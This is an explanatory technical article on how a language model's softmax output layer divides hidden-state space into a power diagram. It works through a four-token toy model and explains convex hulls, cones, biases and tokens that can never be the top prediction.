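# Softmax output layers as power diagrams, and tokens a language model can never predict

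## From hidden state to next token

The softmax output layer is the last step in nearly every large language model. It receives a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and compares it with a stored list for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. There are often more than a hundred thousand tokens, and the layer uses these comparisons to give each one a probability. The comparisons also divide the space of possible hidden states into convex regions, one per token, in a pattern called a power diagram. Some tokens can end up with an empty region, in which case no hidden state makes them the model's top prediction.

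### Tokens and hidden states

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that range from a single character to a whole common word. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose size is written V. A smaller vocabulary saves memory but splits the same text into more tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The smallest model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, and the other five have 250,624. At one stage of training, the team had to feed the smallest model stretches of 40,000 tokens instead of 32,000, because its smaller vocabulary split the same text into more tokens.

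Some entries in a vocabulary don't stand for text. Some mark the end of a document or the start of a user's message, and developers reserve others for later use or add them as padding. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) counted such entries too when they compared the vocabularies of 23 model families in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. One version of Google's Gemma 3 in their comparison has 262,208 entries, while other configurations of the same model have 262,144.

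To predict the next token, the network passes the text so far through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can also be pictured as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Most models then rescale this vector, a step called the final normalisation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of the whole list, which gives all vectors about the same length, and then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The result is the hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, and the model's prediction depends on the text only through h.

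### From hidden state to probabilities

For each token i, the output layer has an unembedding vector W_i, which also has d numbers. The V vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. Some models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, while others, including the K2-Horizon models, learn a separate matrix for this. The output layer may also have an output bias b_i for each token, a number added to that token's score regardless of the hidden state. Many current models have no output biases.

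The score itself is the token's logit:

z_i = W_i·h + b_i

The dot in this formula is the dot product, which is the sum found by multiplying each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adding the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

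Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and dividing by the total, which makes the values sum to one:

p_i = exp(W_i·h + b_i) / Σ_j exp(W_j·h + b_j)

A toy model illustrates this. It has d = 2, no biases, and a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D. For the hidden state h = (1, 1), the output layer computes the following.

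| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| C | (−1, −2) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

For instance, B's logit is (−1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 1, and its probability is 2.72 divided by the column's total of 11.81.

The output layer scores tokens by dot product, so the most likely token's vector need not be the one nearest to the hidden state. In the toy model, the vector nearest to the hidden state (1, 1) is D's, at a distance of about 1.12, while A's is about 1.41 away. Yet A is easily the most likely token, and D comes third. A's vector points in the same direction as D's but is four times as long, so its dot product with any hidden state is four times D's.

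Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by the same amount, the numerator and denominator of the formula grow by the same factor, and the probabilities don't change. Kadav and colleagues point out that one can therefore subtract the same vector from all V unembedding vectors without changing any prediction. For example, subtracting (1, 0) from the four vectors of the toy model lowers each logit at (1, 1) by one, to 1, 0, −4 and −0.5, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predictions therefore depend only on the vectors' positions relative to each other.

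*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) observes that even newer language model designs, which differ a great deal in their inner layers, end with one linear map (here, the dot products) followed by softmax. Whatever follows from the formula therefore holds regardless of the network underneath. Some models depart slightly from the formula. Google's Gemma 4, for example, passes each logit through a curve that flattens out at high and low values, so that no score can grow without limit. This changes the probabilities but not the top prediction, because the curve rises everywhere and the highest logit stays the highest.

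### Greedy decoding and sampling

Softmax gives V probabilities, and the program running the model must then choose one token. Greedy decoding chooses the most probable one. This is the argmax of the probabilities, where argmax means the item at which a quantity reaches its maximum. Because softmax preserves the order of the logits, the most probable token also has the highest logit, so greedy decoding can skip the exponentials. At h = (1, 1), it always returns A.

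Sampling draws a token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. At the same hidden state it returns A about 63 times in a hundred, B 23 times and D 14 times. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new hidden state, and the process repeats.

Most systems that sample also let the user set a temperature T, which divides all logits before softmax is applied. A low temperature sharpens the distribution. With T = 0.5, the toy logits double, so A's probability rises from 0.63 to 0.84 and D's falls from 0.14 to 0.04. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In a layer without biases, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the length of the hidden state, so length controls how confident the prediction is, and direction alone determines which token is most likely.

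Moonshot AI sampled at a temperature of 1.0 for all the benchmark results on the model card of its open-weight model *Kimi K3*. For single-step tasks, it also applied a top-p filter with a threshold of 0.95. This filter keeps tokens in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches at least that threshold, and discards the rest. In the toy model, A and B together reach only 0.86. Adding D brings the total above 0.99, so the filter discards C.

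Sampling can produce a token that never has the highest probability, but greedy decoding cannot. At (1, 1), sampling produces D about one time in seven.

### More tokens than dimensions

The toy model's vocabulary is twice as large as its hidden state, and the imbalance is far greater in real models. The table lists d and V for five open-weight models. The figures for three developers' models come from their own documents: *K2-Horizon*, the *Kimi K3* model card, and the report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For the smaller Gemma 4 model, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a rounded vocabulary size of 262,000, and Kadav and colleagues give the exact size and the value of d.

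| Model | d | V | V divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | about 128,000 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | about 160,000 | 22 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 6,144 | 250,624 | 41 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 2,560 | 250,624 | 98 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 262,144 | 102 |

Small models tend to have a higher ratio of vocabulary size to d, since developers usually use one vocabulary for a whole model family and reduce d in the smaller models. Vocabularies have also grown, from 32,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 to 202,048 in Llama 4 in 2025. The growth has not been steady everywhere. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had a smaller vocabulary than Phi-2, and Phi-4-mini's was then about six times as large as Phi-3-mini's.

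Large vocabularies require a lot of computation because the output layer computes a logit for every token at every step. For Gemma 4 E4B, that means 262,144 dot products of 2,560 numbers each, or about 671 million multiplications, to produce one token. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a way to reduce this work in the small helper network that drafts tokens ahead of the main model, though the main model still scores the full vocabulary. Google's engineers grouped the vocabulary into clusters so that the helper scores only about 4,000 candidates, and the main model accepts nearly as many of its drafts as before.

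All 262,144 logits depend on the same 2,560 numbers, so they cannot vary independently. The toy model has this property too. The vectors of A, B and C add up to (0, 0), so their three logits add up to zero for every hidden state, and the network cannot raise all three together.

### Half-spaces, convex sets and hulls

Token A's logit is 2h₁ and token B's is −h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two coordinates of the hidden state. A scores higher than B wherever 3h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than zero. The points where this expression equals zero form a straight line through the origin, which divides the plane into two half-planes, one where A leads and one where B leads. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in d dimensions it is a hyperplane, a flat boundary of d − 1 dimensions. The two sides are then called half-spaces. Output biases can shift the boundary away from the origin, but it stays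 flat.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled circle is convex, but a crescent is not. Half-spaces are convex, and so is the overlap of any number of them, because the line between two points in the overlap stays inside each half-space.

A weighted average of points is the sum of each point times its weight, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Equal weights on A and B give their midpoint, (0.5, 1), and more weight on A moves the result along the line towards A. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull. If the points are nails in a flat board, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all.

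The convex hull of A, B and C is the triangle with those points as its corners. D lies inside it, since half of A plus a quarter each of B and C is (1, 0) + (−0.25, 0.5) + (−0.25, −0.5) = (0.5, 0).

The obvious hidden state to try for making D win is one that points in D's own direction, such as (1, 0), but there D scores 0.5 and A scores 2. In the opposite direction, at (−1, 0), D scores −0.5 and beats A, which scores −2, but B and C both score 1. At (0, 0) all four tie. The plane has infinitely many other points, so checking them one by one can't rule out a hidden state where D wins.

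The same three questions apply to a vocabulary of four tokens and to one of 250,000. The first is which hidden states yield which token, and the power diagram answers it by mapping the whole space. The second is whether some tokens are never the most probable, whatever the hidden state. Researchers call these tokens unargmaxable. The third is which full sets of probabilities the layer cannot produce. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, and the toy model already has it, because four probabilities that sum to one can vary in three independent ways, while a hidden state with two coordinates can vary in only two.

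## The region where each token wins, and why the regions form a power diagram

In the toy model, the hidden state has two coordinates, x and y. Token A scores higher than B where y is less than 1.5x, higher than C where y is greater than −1.5x, and higher than D where x is positive. A's region is where all three conditions hold, a wedge that opens to the right of the origin. B's region lies above both the x-axis and the line y = 1.5x, and C's is its mirror image below the axis. Three rays from the origin separate these regions. Two run to the right along y = 1.5x and y = −1.5x, and the third is the negative x-axis. The three wedges and their borders fill the plane, so D has no region.

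### Half-spaces and convexity

With any number of dimensions, and with or without biases, token i has a higher logit than token j when

(W_i − W_j)·h > b_j − b_i

For two tokens with different vectors, this condition describes a half-space. Token i must meet one such condition for each of the other V − 1 tokens, so its region is the overlap of V − 1 half-spaces. In Gemma 4 E4B, each token has 262,143 half-spaces in 2,560 dimensions. Some of them may be redundant. In the toy model, A's conditions against B and C already force x to be positive, so its condition against D is redundant.

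Each region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex and therefore a single piece. If a model predicts "bank" both after a sentence about rivers and after one about money, the two hidden states lie in the same connected region.

On the border between two regions, the two tokens are equally probable. Elsewhere, the gap between their logits equals the hidden state's distance from the border multiplied by the distance between the two unembedding vectors. The hidden state (1, 1) is about 0.28 from the border between A and B, and the vectors of A and B are about 3.61 apart. The product is 1, the difference between A's logit of 2 and B's logit of 1, so A is about 2.7 times as probable as B.

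The regions show only which token wins, and the winning token can still have a low probability. At (0.01, 0), A wins with a probability of about 0.255, barely more than the 0.25 that each token has at the origin.

### Completing the square

A Voronoi diagram assigns each point in space to the nearest of a set of points called sites. The Voronoi diagram of the unembedding vectors generally doesn't show where each token wins, because the output layer doesn't choose the nearest vector. A power diagram also gives each site a number called its weight. The power distance from a point to a site is the squared distance minus the weight, and each point is assigned to the site with the smallest power distance. Increasing a site's weight therefore makes it count as nearer.

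A few lines of algebra turn the output layer into such a diagram. The squared distance between the hidden state and a token's vector expands to

|h − W_i|² = |h|² − 2W_i·h + |W_i|²

Since W_i·h is the logit minus the bias, z_i − b_i, this rearranges to

|h − W_i|² − (|W_i|² + 2b_i) = |h|² − 2z_i

The left side is the power distance from h to a site at W_i with weight |W_i|² + 2b_i. On the right, |h|² is the same for every token, so the token with the largest logit has the smallest power distance. The region where each token wins is therefore the cell of its site in the power diagram.

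The toy model has no biases, so the weights are the squared lengths of the vectors: 4, 5, 5 and 0.25. The table shows the calculation at h = (0.5, 0), which is D's vector.

| Token | Squared distance | Weight | Power distance | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 4 | −1.75 | 1 |
| B | 6.25 | 5 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| C | 6.25 | 5 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

D is at distance zero, but A still wins because its weight is 3.75 larger than D's and its squared distance is only 2.25 larger.

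Imai, Iri and Murota (1985), in *Voronoi Diagram in the Laguerre Geometry and Its Applications*, define power distance using circles. Each site is the centre of a circle whose squared radius is the site's weight. For a point outside the circle, the power distance is the squared length of a tangent from the point to the circle. It is zero on the circle and negative inside. The points with equal power distance to two circles form a straight line perpendicular to the line between the centres, and if the circles cross, it passes through both crossing points. In an output layer without biases, each circle's radius is the length of the token's vector, so all the circles pass through the origin, and so do all the borders. A large negative bias can make a weight negative, and then there is no circle to draw. But as Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) note in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*,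 adding the same constant to every weight leaves the diagram unchanged, so the weights can always be made positive.

In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, the border between two sites runs halfway between them. In a power diagram, unequal weights move the border towards the site with the smaller weight, sometimes past it. The halfway line between A and D is x = 1.25, but the weights move the border to x = 0, beyond D's site at x = 0.5. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), which studies power diagrams in the inner layers of networks, also notes that the weights can leave a site outside its own region.

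Even a token that has a region can lose when the hidden state equals its own vector. Suppose the toy vocabulary had a fifth token, E, with the vector (1, 0.8). E would win in a thin wedge about 8 degrees wide, between the lines y = 1.25x and y = 1.67x. At (1, 1.5), for example, it would score 2.2 against 2 for both A and B. But at its own vector E would score 1.64, and A would score 2. Testing each token only at its own vector would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that E could never win.

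### Equivalent forms

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, place the sites at W_i/2 instead, with weights b_i + |W_i|²/4. This looks like a different diagram, but its regions are the same. For any positive number t, a site at tW_i with weight t²|W_i|² + 2tb_i has the power distance

|h − tW_i|² − (t²|W_i|² + 2tb_i) = |h|² − 2tz_i

The token with the largest logit again has the smallest power distance. Setting t = 1 gives the version derived above, and t = ½ gives Ma and Wolfinger's version, where the power distance is |h|² − z_i. In their version, the toy model's sites are (1, 0), (−0.5, 1), (−0.5, −1) and (0.25, 0), with weights 1, 1.25, 1.25 and 0.0625. At (0.5, 0) the power distances are −0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so A still wins.

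Many current models drop the biases, but the weights still depend on the lengths of the vectors, which vary from token to token. So, as Ma and Wolfinger point out, dropping the biases doesn't turn the diagram into an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

### Tilted planes and their shadows

The same map can be drawn in three dimensions by plotting each token's logit as a height above the plane of hidden states. Each token's logits form a tilted plane that rises in the direction of the token's unembedding vector. A longer vector makes the plane steeper, and the bias sets its height at the origin. The highest plane at each point forms part of a surface called the upper envelope, which is a convex bowl made of flat facets. Projecting a facet straight down onto the plane of hidden states gives the region where its token wins.

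As x increases along the line y = 1, the height of B's plane falls (2 − x) and the height of A's rises (2x). They cross at x = 2/3, where both have height 4/3. D's plane has height 1/3 there. It stays below the surface everywhere except above the origin, where all four planes meet.

*Voronoi Diagrams*, a survey chapter by Aurenhammer and Klein (1996), gives the general rule. A site p with weight w corresponds to a plane whose height above the point h is 2h·p − |p|² + w, and h belongs to the site whose plane is highest there. With the site W_i and the weight |W_i|² + 2b_i, this height is twice the logit. Conversely, every upper envelope of non-vertical planes projects to a power diagram. So any classifier that computes several scores of the form W_i·h + b_i and picks the highest divides its inputs into a power diagram, whether or not it models language.

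Ma and Wolfinger use this picture in their proof, but add a bowl whose height above h is |h|². A site with weight zero has a plane that touches the bowl directly above the site, and a positive weight lifts the plane by that amount. The vertical gap between the bowl and the plane is then the power distance. In their version of the toy model, A's site is (1, 0), and the plane that touches the bowl there has height 2x − 1. A's weight of 1 lifts it to 2x, which is A's logit. In their appendix, they refer at one point to the lower envelope of the planes. This should be the upper envelope, since the model picks the highest logit, but the sites and weights in their theorem are correct.

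Nobody could write out the whole power diagram for a real model. Aurenhammer and Klein give a formula for the largest number of corners a power diagram can have, and for 262,144 sites in 2,560 dimensions, that number has more than 3,000 digits.

### When the nearest vector wins

If all the weights are equal, they cancel, and the power diagram becomes an ordinary Voronoi diagram. This happens when all the unembedding vectors have the same length and all the biases are equal, or when each bias is −|W_i|²/2, which makes every weight zero whatever the vectors' lengths. With those biases, D would win in the triangle with corners (1.25, 2.125), (1.25, −2.125) and (−1.58, 0), which contains the hidden states nearer to D's vector than to any other. In the actual toy model, the regions of A, B and C cover that triangle.

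In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) describes the regions as nearest-neighbour regions, which is not true in general. Mabrok considers models that use one matrix for both input and output and have no biases. In the text, Mabrok expands the squared distance as above and correctly concludes that the nearest vector wins when all the vectors have equal length, but omits this condition from the formal definition of a region and from the caption of the accompanying diagram. Using one matrix for input and output does not make the lengths equal. If the toy model also used its four vectors for input, D's vector would still be the nearest at (0.5, 0), and A would still win.

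Mabrok later gives the correct border between two tokens in a model without biases, which is a hyperplane through the origin. The set of points equally distant from two vectors passes through the origin only if the vectors are equally long, so the two descriptions generally conflict. The slip does not affect the paper's main quantity, the "expressibility gap", because its definition does not use distances between hidden states and token vectors. Mabrok defines the gap as the share of hidden states at which the two highest logits differ by less than some threshold.

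### Cones

In a layer without biases, multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change which token wins, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. The same is true if all the biases are equal, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change which one is largest.

The convex hull of the unembedding vectors determines these cones. If a line at right angles to a given direction slides across the hull in that direction, the last point it touches is usually a corner, and that corner's token wins. A token's cone contains all the directions in which its corner sticks out furthest. Mathematicians call the set of cones the normal fan of the hull.

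In the toy model, the hull is the triangle ABC. The outward direction perpendicular to side AB is (2, 3), which lies on the line y = 1.5x, the border between A and B. The other two sides give the other two borders in the same way.

In the plane, the angles of a corner and its cone add up to 180 degrees, so a sharper corner has a wider cone. A's corner measures about 67 degrees and its cone about 113, while B and C have cones of about 124 degrees each. E would add a nearly flat corner of about 172 degrees, so its cone would be only about 8 degrees wide.

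A token with a longer vector does not necessarily win in a larger region. If A and D were the only tokens, each would win in half of the plane, even though A's vector is four times as long, because the border between them passes through the origin. D loses its half to B and C, because at least one of them beats it wherever A does not.

### Biases and bounded regions

Unequal biases can move borders away from the origin, and a region can then be bounded on all sides. If D has a bias of 1.5 and the other tokens have zero bias, D wins inside the triangle with corners (1, 1.5), (1, −1.5) and (−1, 0). At the origin, D's logit is 1.5 and the other logits are zero, so D's probability is about 0.6. Any positive bias would give D a triangle of the same shape, with sides proportional to the bias.

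The length of the hidden state now affects which token wins. At (0.8, 0), D scores 1.9 and A scores 1.6. At (1.6, 0), which has the same direction and twice the length, D scores 2.3 and A scores 3.2.

Bounded regions are slices of cones in a space with one more dimension. If we append a coordinate fixed at 1 to the hidden state, and append each token's bias to its vector, the dot product of the longer vectors equals the original logit, including the bias. The layer therefore has no biases in d + 1 dimensions, and its regions there are cones. The model uses only the slice where the last coordinate is 1, and a region is bounded when this slice cuts right across its cone. Aurenhammer and Klein note that a flat slice through any power diagram is also a power diagram.

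Imai and colleagues proved for circles in the plane that a site at a corner of the hull always has an unbounded region, whatever the weights, and that a site inside the hull has a region that is either bounded or empty. The same holds for an output layer in any number of dimensions, because the dot products grow without limit as the hidden state moves away from the origin, while the biases stay fixed. Only the corners can win far enough out. D lies inside the triangle ABC, so it loses far enough out in every direction, however large its bias.

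Raising a token's bias can only enlarge its region, and any growth comes from neighbouring regions. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a model that generates several tokens at once. The method assigns each of 512 fixed random vectors of length one to the token with the largest sum of dot product and bias, the same formula as for a logit. It sets the biases so that the share of vectors in each token's region matches the token's probability. In training, the shares came within 0.3 per cent of their targets on average. In an ordinary language model, any biases are fixed after training, and only the hidden state changes.

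### One map, many sets of sites

Kadav and colleagues observed that adding the same vector v to every unembedding vector changes no prediction. However, it moves every site of the power diagram by v and changes the weights to |W_i + v|² + 2b_i. The table shows the effect in the toy model when v is (−3, 0).

| Token | Original site | Original weight | New site | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
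| B | (−1, 2) | 5 | (−4, 2) | 20 |
| C | (−1, −2) | 5 | (−4, −2) | 20 |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | (−2.5, 0) | 6.25 |

A's region is still the wedge to the right of the origin, but its site now lies to the left, on the border between B and C. The weights of B and C have grown by exactly enough to offset the movement of the sites.

We can therefore infer little about where a token wins from its site's position alone, and the same is true of the length of its vector and the angle between two vectors. Researchers often use the cosine of that angle to measure how similar two tokens are. For A and B, the shift changes the cosine from −0.45 to 0.89, although every probability stays the same. The shift doesn't change the differences between vectors, or therefore the distances between them. In a model that also uses the matrix for input, the shift would change how the network processes text, but not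 how it computes a prediction from a given hidden state.

A shift can make vectors of unequal length equally long. Without D, adding (1/6, 0) to the vectors of A, B and C would give each a length of 13/6, and the three wedges would then form an ordinary Voronoi diagram of the shifted sites. In a layer without biases, such a shift exists whenever all the vectors lie on a common sphere, wherever its centre is. With D included, no shift can produce an ordinary Voronoi diagram, because D's cell is empty and each site in such a diagram lies in its own cell.

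The regions alone determine even less than the logits do. D's vector could move anywhere inside triangle ABC without changing any region, though D's probabilities would change.

### From circles to language models

Aurenhammer and Klein trace the idea of dividing space among sites to the seventeenth century, when René Descartes drew the universe as convex regions of matter, each revolving around a star. Dirichlet and Voronoi later formally defined the ordinary, unweighted diagram.

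Imai and colleagues extended the Voronoi diagram to circles in the plane. They worked in Laguerre geometry, which represents a circle as a point in three-dimensional space with the radius as its third coordinate. This is why power diagrams are also called Laguerre–Voronoi diagrams. They wanted to solve practical problems such as deciding whether a point lies inside any of n circles, or grouping circles that overlap. The second problem arises in numerical analysis, where overlapping circles give the approximate locations of a matrix's eigenvalues. Their algorithm builds the diagram in time proportional to n log n. They also noticed that a circle's region can be empty, and that a circle can lie entirely outside its own region.

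Ma and Wolfinger's proof relies on the correspondence between spheres and planes in Franz Aurenhammer's 1987 paper on power diagrams. Several mathematicians had noticed by then that power diagrams are projections of convex polyhedra with one more dimension.

In 2019, Balestriero and colleagues applied power diagrams to neural networks built from units that output the largest of several linear scores, each with an offset. The simplest example is the common ReLU unit, which outputs the larger of zero and one such score. They proved that each unit divides its inputs into a power diagram whose sites and weights follow the formula derived above. A whole layer also forms a power diagram, and its number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Each further layer cuts the existing regions into smaller ones. The output layer of a language model is much simpler because it compares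 V scores only once, so it has at most V regions. Ma and Wolfinger applied the result to that layer in July 2026 and proposed that each region is a concept.

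## Tokens whose region is empty

D has no region in the toy model because its vector is a weighted average of the other three, D = A/2 + B/4 + C/4. Taking the dot product of both sides with the hidden state gives the same relation between the logits:

z_D = z_A/2 + z_B/4 + z_C/4

At the hidden state (1, 1), for example, A, B and C score 2, 1 and −3, so D scores 0.5(2) + 0.25(1) + 0.25(−3) = 0.5. Because D's score is always a weighted average of the other three, it can't exceed the largest of them, so at every hidden state at least one of A, B and C scores at least as high as D.

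### The convex-hull theorem

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that in layers without biases, if a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's vectors, then at every hidden state some token on the hull is at least as probable. They called this the stolen probability effect because the outer tokens take probability from the inner ones through their position. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, introduced the word "unargmaxable" for tokens that can never have the highest probability. They note that Thomas Cover had studied the same problem in 1967.

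The proof is the calculation for D with general weights. If W_i lies in the convex hull of the other vectors, there are weights λ_j, none negative and summing to one, with W_i = Σ_j λ_jW_j. The sum runs over the tokens other than i. Taking the dot product with h gives

z_i = Σ_j λ_jz_j ≤ max_j z_j

Nothing in this argument depends on h, so it covers every text and every network that could sit beneath the output layer.

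Conversely, a token whose vector lies outside the hull of the others has the highest logit for some hidden state. Let q be the point of that hull nearest to W_i, and take the hidden state h = W_i − q, which points from q to W_i. No point of the hull lies further in this direction than q, because otherwise the hull would contain a point nearer to W_i. Token i's logit at h therefore exceeds every other token's by at least the squared length of h.

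The token E from the previous section, with the vector (1, 0.8), lies just outside the side AB of the triangle. The nearest point of the triangle is about (0.94, 0.71), and the arrow from there to E points in the direction (2, 3). At the hidden state (2, 3), E scores 4.4 and both A and B score 4. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) points out that a token's distance from the hull is also the largest lead it can have at a hidden state of length one. E's distance is about 0.11, so E can lead by one logit only if the hidden state has a length of at least about 9.

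苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2022), in *Does Your Language Model Have "Unpredictable Words"?*, builds an unargmaxable token by placing its vector at (1, 1) and those of four other tokens one unit above, below, left and right of it. Any nonzero hidden state points within 45 degrees of the direction from (1, 1) to one of these neighbours, and that neighbour scores higher than the token.

Demeter and colleagues observed that rare words often have short vectors, which may put them inside the hull. But a vector's length alone doesn't generally determine whether it is inside. The previous section's shift of (−3, 0) makes D's vector two and a half times as long as A's, but D is still the same weighted average of A, B and C, because the weights sum to one. As 苏剑林 mentions, no token is unargmaxable in the special case where all the vectors are distinct and equally long. The vectors then lie on a sphere, and a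 point on a sphere is never a weighted average of other points on it.

The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine whether a token's region is empty. Demeter and colleagues attribute stolen probability to the arrangement of the vectors, and distinguish it from the softmax bottleneck, which comes from the number of dimensions. Moving D to (−2, 0) would make all four tokens corners of the hull, and each would have the highest logit in its own wedge of the plane. The hidden state would still have only two coordinates, so the softmax bottleneck would remain.

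Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that someone who can recover the set of outputs a model can produce could identify its unargmaxable tokens without seeing the unembedding vectors. This is possible because the same weights link the vectors and the logits.

Ma and Wolfinger write that the number of cells in the power diagram equals the vocabulary size. The theorem shows that this is true only if empty cells count. The toy model, for example, has four tokens but only three nonempty regions. Since they define a concept as a cell, D's cell would be a concept that contains no hidden states.

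### Ties and duplicates

In a layer without biases, every logit is zero at the origin, so all tokens tie for first place. If ties counted as wins, every token would be argmaxable. In the doctoral thesis *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*, Grivas (2024) therefore requires a token to be the only winner at some hidden state. The definition of a region as the set of hidden states where a token has the strictly highest logit also excludes ties.

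The table shows the best result possible for a token in a layer without biases, depending on where its vector lies. It assumes that the vectors do not all lie in a single hyperplane.

| Position of the token's vector | Best result |
|---|---|
| Corner of the hull, no duplicate | Wins alone throughout a region |
| Corner of the hull, with a duplicate | Ties with its duplicate throughout a region |
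| On an edge or face of the hull, but not a corner | Ties with the corners of that edge or face, where their regions meet |
| Strictly inside the hull | Ties only at the origin |

A token F at (0.5, 1), the midpoint of A and B, would illustrate the third case. Its logit is the average of A's and B's, so it lies between them unless they are equal, in which case all three tie. On the border between the regions of A and B, all three would share first place. A hidden state is unlikely to land exactly on such a border, so these ties matter little in practice.

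Duplicates matter more, because they tie everywhere. Suppose a second token had A's vector, (2, 0). Both tokens would sit at a corner of the triangle, so the theorem of Demeter and colleagues, which concerns points inside the hull of the whole vocabulary, would not apply to them. Both would still be unargmaxable, because each lies in the hull of the *other* vectors, with all the weight on its duplicate. A decoder that breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered token would produce that token throughout A's original region and never produce the other. Pappalardo counts both as unable to win, because the choice between them depends on the tie rule, not the model.

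Finlayson and colleagues define an unargmaxable token as one that always has less probability than some other token, and they equate this with its output vector lying in the hull of the others. The equivalence fails when tokens share an output vector at a corner of the hull, because each lies in the hull of the others but can tie for the highest probability. Such cases do occur. Pappalardo found 2,212 exact duplicates among the output vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba.

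### The exact condition with biases

As the previous section showed, any positive bias gives D a triangular region. With a bias of 0.3, the region's corners are (0.2, 0.3), (0.2, −0.3) and (−0.2, 0). D's vector is still a weighted average of the others, but its logit is 0.3 higher than the same weighted average of their logits.

With biases, token i is unargmaxable if and only if there are weights λ_j on the other tokens, none negative and summing to one, that satisfy both

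Σ_j λ_jW_j = W_i and Σ_j λ_jb_j ≥ b_i

One direction follows as before. If such weights exist, token i's logit is at most the weighted average of the other logits, so it can't be the highest. In a layer without biases, the second condition always holds, so the result reduces to the convex-hull theorem.

The other tokens' biases affect whether D has a region only through their weighted average. We could also give D a region without raising its bias, by lowering A's to −0.6 and leaving the rest at zero. The average is then −0.3, which is less than D's bias of zero. At (0.2, 0), for instance, D scores 0.1 and the other three each score −0.2.

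In a large vocabulary, many sets of weights can produce the same vector, and one set that meets both conditions is enough to rule the token out. Suppose D's bias is 0.3 again, and we add a token K at (−1, 0) with a bias of 0.8. D is also the midpoint of A and K, whose average bias of 0.4 is higher than D's, so D can no longer win. D beats K only where x is greater than 1/3, but A beats D wherever x is greater than 0.2.

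Linear programming duality explains why no other obstacle can exist. Define a token's lead as its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. The token has a region if its lead is positive somewhere. We can think of the search for the largest lead as a game in which one player chooses the hidden state h and tries to make the lead large. The other player spreads weights λ_j over the rival tokens and tries to make token i's average lead over them small. That average is

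(W_i − Σ_j λ_jW_j)·h + b_i − Σ_j λ_jb_j

For a fixed h, the second player does best by putting all the weight on the strongest rival, which gives the lead as defined. By duality, the final value is the same if the second player moves first. The second player must then choose weights that make the bracket zero, because otherwise the first player can make the expression arbitrarily large by moving h far enough in the direction of the bracket. If no weights make the bracket zero, W_i lies outside the hull of the others, and the lead can grow without limit. If some do, the largest possible lead is the smallest value of b_i − Σ_j λ_jb_j over those weights, and the token can win only if this value is positive.

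For D, only one set of weights works, so its largest lead equals its bias of 0.3. D has this lead at the origin, where the other three tokens all score zero.

Each token has either a hidden state at which it wins or a set of weights that rules it out, but not both. Finding either one can take a lot of computation, but checking it is easy.

苏剑林 derives a test for unargmaxable tokens from the same exchange of moves, using von Neumann's minimax theorem. In this version the hidden state can have a length of at most r, and the largest lead is the minimum, over all weights, of

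r|W_i − Σ_j λ_jW_j| + b_i − Σ_j λ_jb_j

苏剑林 then drops the biases, reasoning that they have little influence when r is large. This reasoning fails for tokens inside the hull, because some weights make the first term zero however large r is, and the biases alone then determine the outcome. If D's bias is 0.3, for example, the full formula gives a lead of 0.3 for every r, but the shortened formula gives zero and would wrongly classify D as unargmaxable.

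### Biases as heights

We can picture this condition by plotting each token's bias as a height above its unembedding vector, rather than logits above hidden states as in the previous section. The upper surface of the convex hull of the other tokens' points forms a roof. The roof's height above W_i is the largest average bias over all weights that produce W_i. Token i has a region if its point is above the roof, or if W_i lies beyond the roof's edge.

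In the toy model, the roof over triangle ABC is flat at height zero. D's point is 0.3 above it, and this vertical gap is D's largest lead. Adding K raises part of the roof to a height of 0.4 at D's position, which is above D's point. Ma and Wolfinger use the same hull upside down, with all the vectors halved. They set each site's height to its squared length minus its weight, which equals the negative of the token's bias.

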